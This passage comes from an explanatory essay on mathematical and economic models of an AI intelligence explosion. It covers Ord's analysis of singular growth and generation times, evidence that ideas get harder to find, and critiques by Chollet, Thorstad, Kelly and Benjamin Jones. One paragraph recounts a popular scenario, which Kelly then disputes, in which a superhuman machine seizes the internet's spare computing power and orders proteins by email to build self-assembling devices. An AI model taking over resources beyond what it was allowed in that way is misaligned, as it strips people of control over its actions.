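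The derivation makes research depend only on labour and existing knowledge, with no separate term for experiments. It also assumes that AI systems do all the research, although Ord notes that modellers can include a mixture of people and AI. These simplifications can overstate growth, while holding compute constant can understate it, because extra chips would add to the workforce. The algebra shows why it matters so much whether the return on AI research is above 1, but researchers would have to measure the return to find out.

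### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the growth equation, any exponent above 1 leads to infinity. This might suggest that all growth faster than exponential must do so. Ord shows that the conclusion comes from using a power of A, and he replaces A^p with any function f(A):

dA/dt = f(A)

If the technology is at level A, the time it needs to gain a small amount dA is that amount divided by the speed, or dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the date of the infinity, t*:

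t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive, so that progress never stalls. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, going from 1 to 2 takes half a year, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter of a year, and A reaches infinity after one year. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes 8.3 months, so growth is exponential and A never reaches infinity in a finite time. The function A × log A lies between the two. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But the doublings do not shorten quickly enough for A to reach infinity in a finite time.

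If A starts at 2, with natural logarithms and k again at 1 per year, the first doubling takes 8.3 months, the second takes 4.9 months, and the ninety-ninth takes less than four days. The total time still grows without limit as the doublings continue, so A is finite at every date. It has 45 digits after five years and more than 6,600 after ten.

Moravec had come across this case in 2003. He tried A × (1 + log A) and got what he called a "vastly fast double exponential" with no singularity. When he squared the logarithm, the singularity returned. Ord describes a family of such borderline functions, made by multiplying A × log A by log log A, then by log log log A, and so on. None of them produces a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 does.

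Kurzweil thought a function this close to the border was more plausible than a power above 1. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes an exchange with Moravec and Vinge in which he reasoned that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n. Multiplying by n gives n × log n for the whole network. Ord offers a similar explanation for AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, total progress could be proportional to A × log A. He adds that stepping on toes or fishing out could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

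Measurements cannot show whether the blow-up condition holds, because it depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and researchers can observe only the levels that AI has already reached. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would never reach infinity, even if the pattern continued forever. Accelerating growth is evidence for a strong feedback loop, and it may be alarming in itself, but it does not show whether the growth is singular.

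### Generation time

In all these equations, improvements feed back continuously, as if an AI system became a slightly better researcher at every instant. In practice, developers train a system, use it to help build the next one, and wait for that one to be ready. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. That delay is short enough to ignore, but a cycle of AI development can take months or years.

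If f(A) = A² and the feedback is continuous, a system that starts at level 1 reaches infinity after one year. If the feedback instead arrives once a year, the system gains 1 in the first year and reaches 2. The next generation gains 4 and reaches 6, and later generations reach 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After five years A is enormous but finite. It will still be finite after 500 years, because each of the 500 steps adds a finite amount.

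If the generation time, here one year, has any minimum, however short, growth cannot be singular. Ord's theorem sets out what singular growth from such steps requires:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
- The gains must add up to an unlimited total.

The technology passes every finite level within a finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, the system completes only finitely many steps by any date. If the gains have a finite total, the technology never rises above some ceiling. When both conditions hold, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. Ord names the condition on time after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many stages.

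Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if generation times approach zero fast enough. If successive generations take one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. A thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. If they take one year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, all of them together take less than 20 months.

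Ord uses two extreme cases to show how much singular growth depends on generation times. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the generation number, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is extraordinarily fast but not singular. In the second, generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

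The second case also shows why the theorem is a poor guide to how fast growth would be in practice. If the first generation takes a year, growth becomes infinite after about a century, and A takes roughly a million generations to rise by 14. Over any period that matters to people, the growth that never becomes infinite would be far greater.

The theorem distinguishes generation time from doubling time, the figure analysts report more often. In the example with one generation a year, A rises from 42 to 1,806 in the fourth year, so its doubling time averages 2.2 months that year and 1.1 months in the fifth. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at one year. A shrinking doubling time is a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but singular growth requires the loop itself to speed up without limit.

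### Solomonoff's example with a floor

The simplified version of Solomonoff's argument meets both of Ord's conditions, because each generation takes half as long as the last and the gains keep growing. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months, but every doubling after that also takes three months.

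| Years | Computing speed without a floor | Computing speed with a floor of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two columns are identical for the first three years and nine months. After that, speed with the floor grows exponentially, rising sixteenfold every year. The floor removes the singularity, but after ten years computers would still be more than 500 million times as fast as at the start, if nothing else intervened.

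Ord thinks generation time probably has a lower limit. He estimates that the loops that could improve AI range from decades, for developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to seconds, for changing the software around a finished model, such as its instructions and tools. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they alter only a small part of what makes an AI system a good researcher.

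He therefore pictures an intelligence explosion differently. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, provided each generation still improves on the last by about the same percentage. If each generation adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear instead. In either case, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit on its capability.

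Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would be useful even to people with no interest in singular growth, because they would show whether the loop was speeding up and whether it had reached a floor, which doubling times alone might hide. He also warns against taking comfort from the theorem, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

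### Why modellers do not expect infinity

Like most people who work on such models, Solomonoff doubted that the infinity his model predicted would occur. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among nine meanings of the technological singularity and comments that few people, if any, find it plausible. He names the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe, as a possible exception. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes the infinity will happen.

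Kurzweil rejected the idea of an infinite singularity. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation, memory or anything else measurable. He speculated that a future intelligence might spread into other universes and so exceed any finite level, but he put the capacity of this universe at a large finite number. The book's appendix contains equations that do allow singular growth. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) points out that Kurzweil derived them and then dismissed the result because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite.

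That is a good reason to doubt the last part of the curve, but not the part before it. Sandberg also questions how Kurzweil's equations avoid infinity. In them, computing resources grow exponentially regardless of how fast knowledge grows. If greater knowledge also increased those resources, for example by making the economy richer, the equations would lead to a singularity. Kurzweil's finite result therefore depends on leaving out this feedback loop, which his general argument gives little reason to exclude.

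Economists have sometimes made a similar choice on purpose. Sandberg describes models whose builders chose equations for knowledge that rule out explosive growth, because they thought infinite knowledge in a finite time was impossible. He objects that no model of growth has to hold forever. Einstein's equations for gravity also produce infinities, and physicists treat these as the places where the theory stops applying and still use it elsewhere.

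Human population growth is a historical example. Several researchers found that for a long time the population closely followed a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993, which Sandberg summarises. More people have more new ideas, and better technology allows the land to support more people. The percentage growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population, which is the growth equation with p = 2. The model described a real feedback loop and fitted much of history, but since 1970 the population has fallen short of the curve instead of continuing towards infinity as the equation predicted.

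An intelligence explosion could likewise follow singular growth for a while and then depart from it. Ord points out that the curve climbs so steeply near the end that it might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability. In the table for p = 1.2, A rises from 98 to 3,125 in the fourth year alone. Growth would stop at nearly the same date whether it reached 3,000 times today's level or 3 billion, but the outcome would be very different. The equations can't be used to choose between these figures because they don't include a ceiling. The ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the limits of physics, the available data or the kind of AI system that starts the process.

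### Efficiency and intelligence

The derivation from Jones's model defines A as efficiency, so an explosion in A is an explosion in the research labour that a given stock of chips can supply. Ord says that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and not an intelligence explosion. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can run a thousand times as many artificial researchers, or the same number at a thousand times the speed, even if none of them has become cleverer. Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast for a thousand years is the extreme case of greater speed without greater intelligence.

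Ord regards these models as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more productive. This is reasonable if the rest of the model is right, but the true rate could be lower if research needs experiments that the equation leaves out. Ord acknowledges that nobody has yet modelled the growth of intelligence itself.

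One obstacle is that intelligence has no agreed unit. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs, which predict the results of games, have risen roughly in a straight line over time. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of beating a given opponent, so those odds have grown exponentially. A claim that progress in AI is exponential, or that it has diminishing returns, may reflect the choice of scale as much as the programs themselves.

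Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and a chess program with infinite strength would also have an infinite Elo rating. The exceptions are measures that reach infinity when another measure reaches a finite maximum. If an AI system fails on one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system stops failing altogether, that average becomes infinite, while its success rate has only risen from 90 per cent to 100.

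Ord thinks that a widely used measure of AI progress behaves somewhat like this. The research organisation METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or learn poorly from little experience, and another system might solve much harder problems.

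Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that in fields without such checks, performance might level off even with unlimited compute. The efficiency in the equations could then go to infinity without producing a system that is better than people at every kind of research.

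## The case that discoveries get harder to find

A feedback loop in research speeds up only if the workforce of AI researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists who measured this difficulty among human researchers found it rising in nearly every case they studied.

### Research productivity

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and it later takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so their figure also includes spending on equipment.

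The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Across the whole US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so each researcher now contributes about a forty-first as much to growth. The paper also finds falling returns in medicine. One measure is the number of newly approved drugs. Another compares the years of life gained from lower death rates for cancer and heart disease with the number of papers and clinical trials on each disease.

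| What improved | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| US farm productivity | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 19 |
| US corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% or 9.9% | 11 or 7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 |

The higher figure for corn counts only research on the seeds, and the lower one adds research on pests and weeds. A more cautious version of the calculation uses a measure of researchers' pay that rises a percentage point faster each year, which makes every fall a percentage point smaller. In a follow-up cited on the research blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

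An OECD review of the ensuing debate found considerable agreement about the data. The dispute is over which measure to use. A constant research effort does not produce constant percentage growth, but a comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why percentage growth should be the benchmark. The average chip researcher in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to each chip per year as one in 1971, so by that measure ideas became far easier to find.

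For a feedback loop, the percentage measure is more useful, because doubling a chip's power doubles the number of artificial researchers it can run, whatever the starting level. But the loop also depends on how much improvement extra research produces. Between 1971 and 2014, transistors per chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. The return to research was therefore about 5, assuming that yearly and cumulative effort grew at similar rates. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the whole economy and 0.1 to 0.2 for corn.

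Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chip research had a much higher return. A feedback loop can therefore speed up even while research productivity falls. The loop would accelerate if AI research resembled chip research, but fade if it resembled corn breeding.

### Searching for better ideas

One explanation for falling research productivity treats research as a search through ideas of random value. Only the best idea found so far counts, as when a farmer plants the best seed available. Progress then depends on how often a new idea beats the current best, which depends on how common very good ideas are.

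Suppose the values of ideas have a thin tail, meaning that very good ideas quickly become rare. In the standard example, the exponential distribution with an average of 1, the chance that an idea is worth more than x is e^(−x). Among N ideas, the expected number worth more than x is N × e^(−x), which falls to one when x equals ln N. The average value of the best idea is slightly higher:

best of N ideas ≈ ln N + 0.58

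The best of 1,000 ideas is worth about 7.5 on average, and the best of 1,000,000 about 14.4. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas tried adds about 2.3. Researchers who have already tried a million ideas would have to try a billion in all to gain another 6.9.

Exceptional ideas are less rare when the distribution of ideas has a fat tail. In a Pareto distribution, for example, the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. In the table, this chance is 1/x³.

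| Ideas tried | Best idea, thin tail | Best idea, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 12.1 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 135 |

Every tenfold increase in search now multiplies the best value by 2.15 instead of adding 2.3. If the number of ideas tried grows exponentially, the best idea improves exponentially when the tail is fat, but only linearly when it is thin. The economist Samuel Kortum, who modelled research this way in 1997, concluded that steady economic growth required a Pareto tail.

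In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), the economist Charles Jones showed that growth can be exponential even when the distribution of idea values has a thin tail. He combined Kortum's random search with Weitzman's view of new ideas as combinations of old ones. If any set of ingredients can make a recipe, 10 ingredients allow about 1,000 recipes and 20 allow about a million. The value of the best recipe rises only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, but that number rises exponentially with the number of ingredients. The best recipe's value therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, from about 7.5 with 10 ingredients to 14.4 with 20 and 28.3 with 40. If researchers add ingredients at an exponential rate, that value also grows exponentially.

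Jones notes that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe, so no one could test them all. Even 40 ingredients make more than a trillion recipes, about a million times as many as 20 do. If researchers have to test each recipe at the same cost, they are limited by the number of tests they can run, and each tenfold increase in testing again adds only 2.3. To do better, they need a less expensive way to rule out bad recipes than testing them. AI may be able to do this where it can predict test results, but its predictions have to be reliable for the rare, unusual recipes that would beat the current best.

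### Computing power in five fields

The history of computing shows a pattern similar to the search model's. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records on computing power and performance in five fields and found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
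|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% across forecast lengths |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In weather forecasting, the US agency NOAA increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

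The evidence is uneven. The protein result rests on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and his co-authors checked gave enough information about computing power. For oil, they used only BP's exploratory offshore wells, leaving out three other companies for lack of reliable data. They also removed a downward trend from the BP results. With the same computing power, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out. By these estimates, BP would have had to double its computing power every year to keep its success rate steady.

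The effects of better computers are also hard to separate from those of better programs, since both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat him. Yet their regression attributes only 12 per cent of the variation in chess performance to factors other than computing power. They defend their causal interpretation with experiments in the five fields, such as NOAA's tests of whether longer calculations improve a forecast. Those experiments are good evidence that more computing power helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 88 per cent of the progress in chess.

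The pattern also depends on how performance is measured. A gain of 242 Elo points, for example, means about four times the odds of beating the same opponent. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the odds by about four, which is a diminishing return but much better than adding a fixed amount. Other measures have limits. A forecast error can't fall below zero, and AlphaFold 2 had already reached 92 out of 100 on the protein scale.

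Later AI results only partly fit the pattern. The test loss of language models and the scores of OpenAI's o1 in competition mathematics roughly follow it, but METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Compute and algorithmic efficiency also grew exponentially over the same years, so returns may still be diminishing. Even so, exponential growth in inputs can produce more than linear growth in a measure that people care about.

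### Chollet's simulation

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) used a small simulation to argue that self-improving AI would stall. He began with the claim that science advances at a constant rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. He offered little evidence beyond his impression that, for example, physics made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years.

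In the simulation, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that give the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet's figures do not fit his conclusion that impact falls exponentially. If the fall from 801 to 310 had continued at the same rate, the third researcher would have achieved only 120. With random costs and impacts of this kind, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort, at least until researchers have collected about two-thirds of the available impact. Under that rule, if the first researcher achieves 801, the second would achieve 332 and the third 255.

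The difference affects his second model, of an AI system that uses each discovery to speed up the next, because there he assumed that the impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor. If each discovery is worth half the previous one, all of them together are worth only twice the first. The system's speed therefore has a limit, while its discoveries keep getting smaller, and progress fades to nothing unless someone supplies exponentially more computing power. Under the square-root rule, a system whose research speed is proportional to its accumulated discoveries would not produce an intelligence explosion, but it would make steady, linear progress on fixed hardware until the field began to run out of discoveries.

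Both versions assume that the field has a fixed stock of discoveries. Chollet recognised that new paradigms open new fields, as the invention of the transistor did, but answered that paradigms also come from a finite stock and become harder to find. He accepted that progress would be proportional to effort if the stock were infinite, and that a large enough stock could let an AI system improve exponentially for a while. This is a considerable concession, because an intelligence explosion needs only a large stock, and his model gives no way to estimate the stock's size. He said he had no data to test the model.

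In a second essay, in 2017, Chollet criticised the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted this passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) and answered that the description fits people well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the technology of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517.

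The chimpanzee comparison is a good reason to think that greater intelligence can bring much greater power. The comparison with people in 1517 supports Chollet's case more than MIRI's, because their brains were much the same as ours. The difference is five centuries of accumulated knowledge and equipment. Neither comparison shows how much further research into intelligence would yield. MIRI's more relevant example was the fast improvement of Go programs in the year of Chollet's essay, which happened without any program redesigning itself. It suggests that a field can still have large gains left after decades of work.

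### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad built a broader case on the same economic evidence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted that AI may approach human intelligence and questioned only whether its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He considered such growth so unusual that it needs exceptionally strong evidence, and gave four reasons to expect less:

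- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and physical laws limit growth.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He argued against a narrower claim than the title may suggest. He set aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he considered highly contentious but worth taking seriously. Someone who expects AI to compress a century of research into a decade could accept most of his argument.

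On the first reason, Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement. If each improvement takes 5 per cent more work than the last, the hundredth takes about 125 times as much work as the first. But if each improvement also makes the researchers 6 per cent more productive, they complete the hundredth in about 40 per cent of the time the first one took. Research inputs can grow faster than difficulty, as they did in chip research, and in a feedback loop the discoveries themselves produce some of that growth. Thorstad acknowledges that many models predicting explosive growth already include declining research productivity.

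Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how much depends on the size of the decline. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supposed that a constant research effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If AI systems took over the research and their effort grew with their capacity, their capacity would become infinite at a finite date. Thorstad objected that the effort had not been constant, because the amount chip research needed had grown 18-fold by 2014.

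The objection is correct, but on its own it changes the result little. Bostrom's assumptions give the growth equation an exponent of 2. If the return to research is about 5, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, the exponent falls only to about 1.8, which still produces singular growth.

Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends much more on his last reason. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, and asks anyone who disagrees to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon is a candidate, although it covers only certain kinds of computer task.

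Even if each copy of an AI system grows more intelligent only slowly, though, the loop can still gain researchers, as in Ord's efficiency explosion. Slow growth does make the loop less likely to produce machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against that outcome than against a large acceleration of research.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, a gain in general intelligence need not bring an equal gain in the skill that drives the self-improvement loop.

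### Human returns and machine researchers

All the economic estimates are based on human researchers, so some of the measured decline may reflect human limitations. As knowledge accumulates, people need more years of training to reach the frontier and have to specialise more narrowly. Thorstad accepts that AI systems would handle this better, but he argues that the remaining problems get harder whoever works on them, because any sensible search makes the easier discoveries first.

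He is probably right that machines cannot escape diminishing returns, but their returns may diminish at a different rate, and a moderate difference could decide whether growth accelerates. Suppose the return to research in some field is 0.8, which is low enough that a feedback loop would fade. If about a third of the rising difficulty comes from the time people need to learn what is already known, removing that third raises the return to about 1.2, and the loop accelerates.

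The return could also fall, because copies of one AI system may have the same ideas and repeat one another's work more often than people do. If this duplication meant that doubling the researchers increased the pace of progress by only 62 instead of 100 per cent, the return would fall back to about 0.8. The historical record can't show which effect is larger, because it contains no large workforce of machine researchers.

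Bottlenecks also raise the question of how well the past predicts the future. Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, notes that if a step that takes a tenth of a process's time can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This limit holds for a fixed process, but researchers can reorganise the work to use less of the slow step. If they cut it from a tenth of the original time to a hundredth, the limit rises from ten times to a hundred.

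Oil companies used computing to do something similar. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues cite, 30 to 35 per cent of wells succeed without three-dimensional models of the rock, built from the echoes of seismic waves, and about 70 per cent succeed with them. The models therefore reduce the number of wells a company needs to drill for each success from three to about one and a half. Better models could reduce that number further, but even with a perfect model, the company would have to drill one well for each success.

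## The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

Kevin Kelly's late 2008 essay *Thinkism* argued that most of science includes a physical step that thinking can't replace. An oil company, for example, still has to drill even if it has a perfect model of the rock. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems on its own.

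Kelly was answering a scenario popular among believers in the singularity, in which a machine smarter than any person takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold a few hours later. It then orders proteins from a dozen laboratories by email. Two days later they arrive and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced devices. Kelly imagined such a machine appearing on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

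Kelly accepted that machines could become smarter than people and would speed up science. But he argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything ever published, because the literature does not contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, and those on living cells take days, months or years. He wrote that an intelligence that builds no prototypes and has no failures "can have thoughts but not results". In his view, even physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

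This is a good argument against a transformation that takes days. Kelly did not say how large a speed-up he would expect over years. The size would depend on how much of research is thinking.

### How much faster a project can run

When experiments take a tenth of a project's time, even instant thinking can make the project only ten times as fast, which is the limit that Thorstad cited. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

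speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that goes on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In every row, making thinking instant adds little once it is already a thousand times faster. The share of time spent thinking matters much more. Kelly suspected this share was small, but he had no figures, and it must differ greatly between a mathematician and a cancer researcher.

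The calculation also assumes the experiments stay the same, although better planning might make many of them unnecessary. Much of the disagreement about thinkism is therefore over how much intelligence can reduce the experimental work.

### Weak links

Economists generalize this arithmetic in weak-link models, where output depends mostly on the tasks that go worst. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied these models to AI in 2017 and argued that the essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however well machines do everything else.

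Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model of this kind for a single field of research. It divides the work into many tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, with "machines" including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress is proportional to an average over all the tasks:

R = [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

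Here r(j) is the output at task j, and θ (theta) determines the kind of average. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which the slowest tasks count most. If two equally important tasks both run at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean, and a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

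In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, they compared teams of different people, so their estimates are only indirect evidence about machines that replace people. Benjamin Jones says that in his own work, a computer takes a minute to do a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not improved at anything like that rate.

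About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on things other than labour. The table starts from that share, sets θ at −1, and assumes that AI and other machines become infinitely productive at the tasks in the first column. The third column uses Jones's formula, and the fourth uses Amdahl's law.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Share of the original work left | Speed-up in Jones's model | Speed-up under Amdahl's law |
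|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All non-labour and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All non-labour and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 | 3 |
| All non-labour and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

Jones's figures are the squares of the others because his model assumes that a laboratory moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which speed up in proportion. When a fifteenth of the work is left, the laboratory finishes 15 times as fast. It can also spend 15 times as much on each remaining task, so the total speedup is 15 times 15, or 225. Extra money can hire technicians and buy telescope time, but it cannot make a mouse age faster. For research that involves a lot of waiting, the right-hand column is probably the better guide.

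Jones concludes that the share of human tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does them. With a θ of −1, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI does about half of those tasks. If extra money could not speed up the rest, the threshold would be about 85 per cent. Jones expects that a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in mathematics and software, which consist almost entirely of thinking, but much less in drug development or particle physics. Tests that need scarce chips limit AI research in the same way that slow experiments limit other fields.

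Industries can also be weak links, since rapid progress in a few raises living standards less if the others lag. But Jones points out that even a modest acceleration would matter. If growth in living standards rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as today instead of about 15 times.

### Cheaper tools and dearer drugs

Medicine is the best-documented case of research tools improving enormously without a matching gain in results. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, doubling about every nine years. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law" in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) contrasted the trend with the improvement in research tools.

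| Task | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Sequencing DNA | over a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Making drug-like molecules | perhaps 800 times as many per chemist over the 1980s and 1990s |
| Finding a protein's structure with X-rays | at least 1,000 times fewer hours of work than 50 years earlier |
| Testing collections of compounds against a protein | ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s |

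Over the same period, drug candidates became more likely to fail in clinical trials than they had been in the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley looked for an explanation in the tests that researchers use to choose candidates, such as experiments on cell cultures or mice. In their model, each candidate has one score in the test and another for how well it would work in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the test's "predictive validity". A test with a correlation of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, while one with a correlation of 0 does no better than chance.

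Suppose researchers test many candidates and choose the one with the highest score. The table shows how many standard deviations better than the average candidate it would be in patients, on average.

| Correlation | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested | 1,000,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 2.92 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the choice almost as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley likewise found that a gain of 0.1 can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold difference in the number tested. They expected most people in drug discovery to consider a change of that size small or impossible to measure.

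Using several poor tests is less efficient than using one good test. In an example where one candidate in ten is good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 tested. Two tests at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70. The single test also leads to fewer wrong choices.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average validity of these tests has fallen. When a disease has a good test, researchers find good treatments and move on, leaving the diseases that have poor tests. Companies also switched to fast tests on isolated proteins, though an isolated protein resembles a patient less than a living animal does. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview for Lubroth, Scannell described how chemists developed drugs against stomach acid in the early 1970s. They used live animals and tested very few compounds. Each round was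 slow and expensive, but it showed a drug's potency and side effects together.

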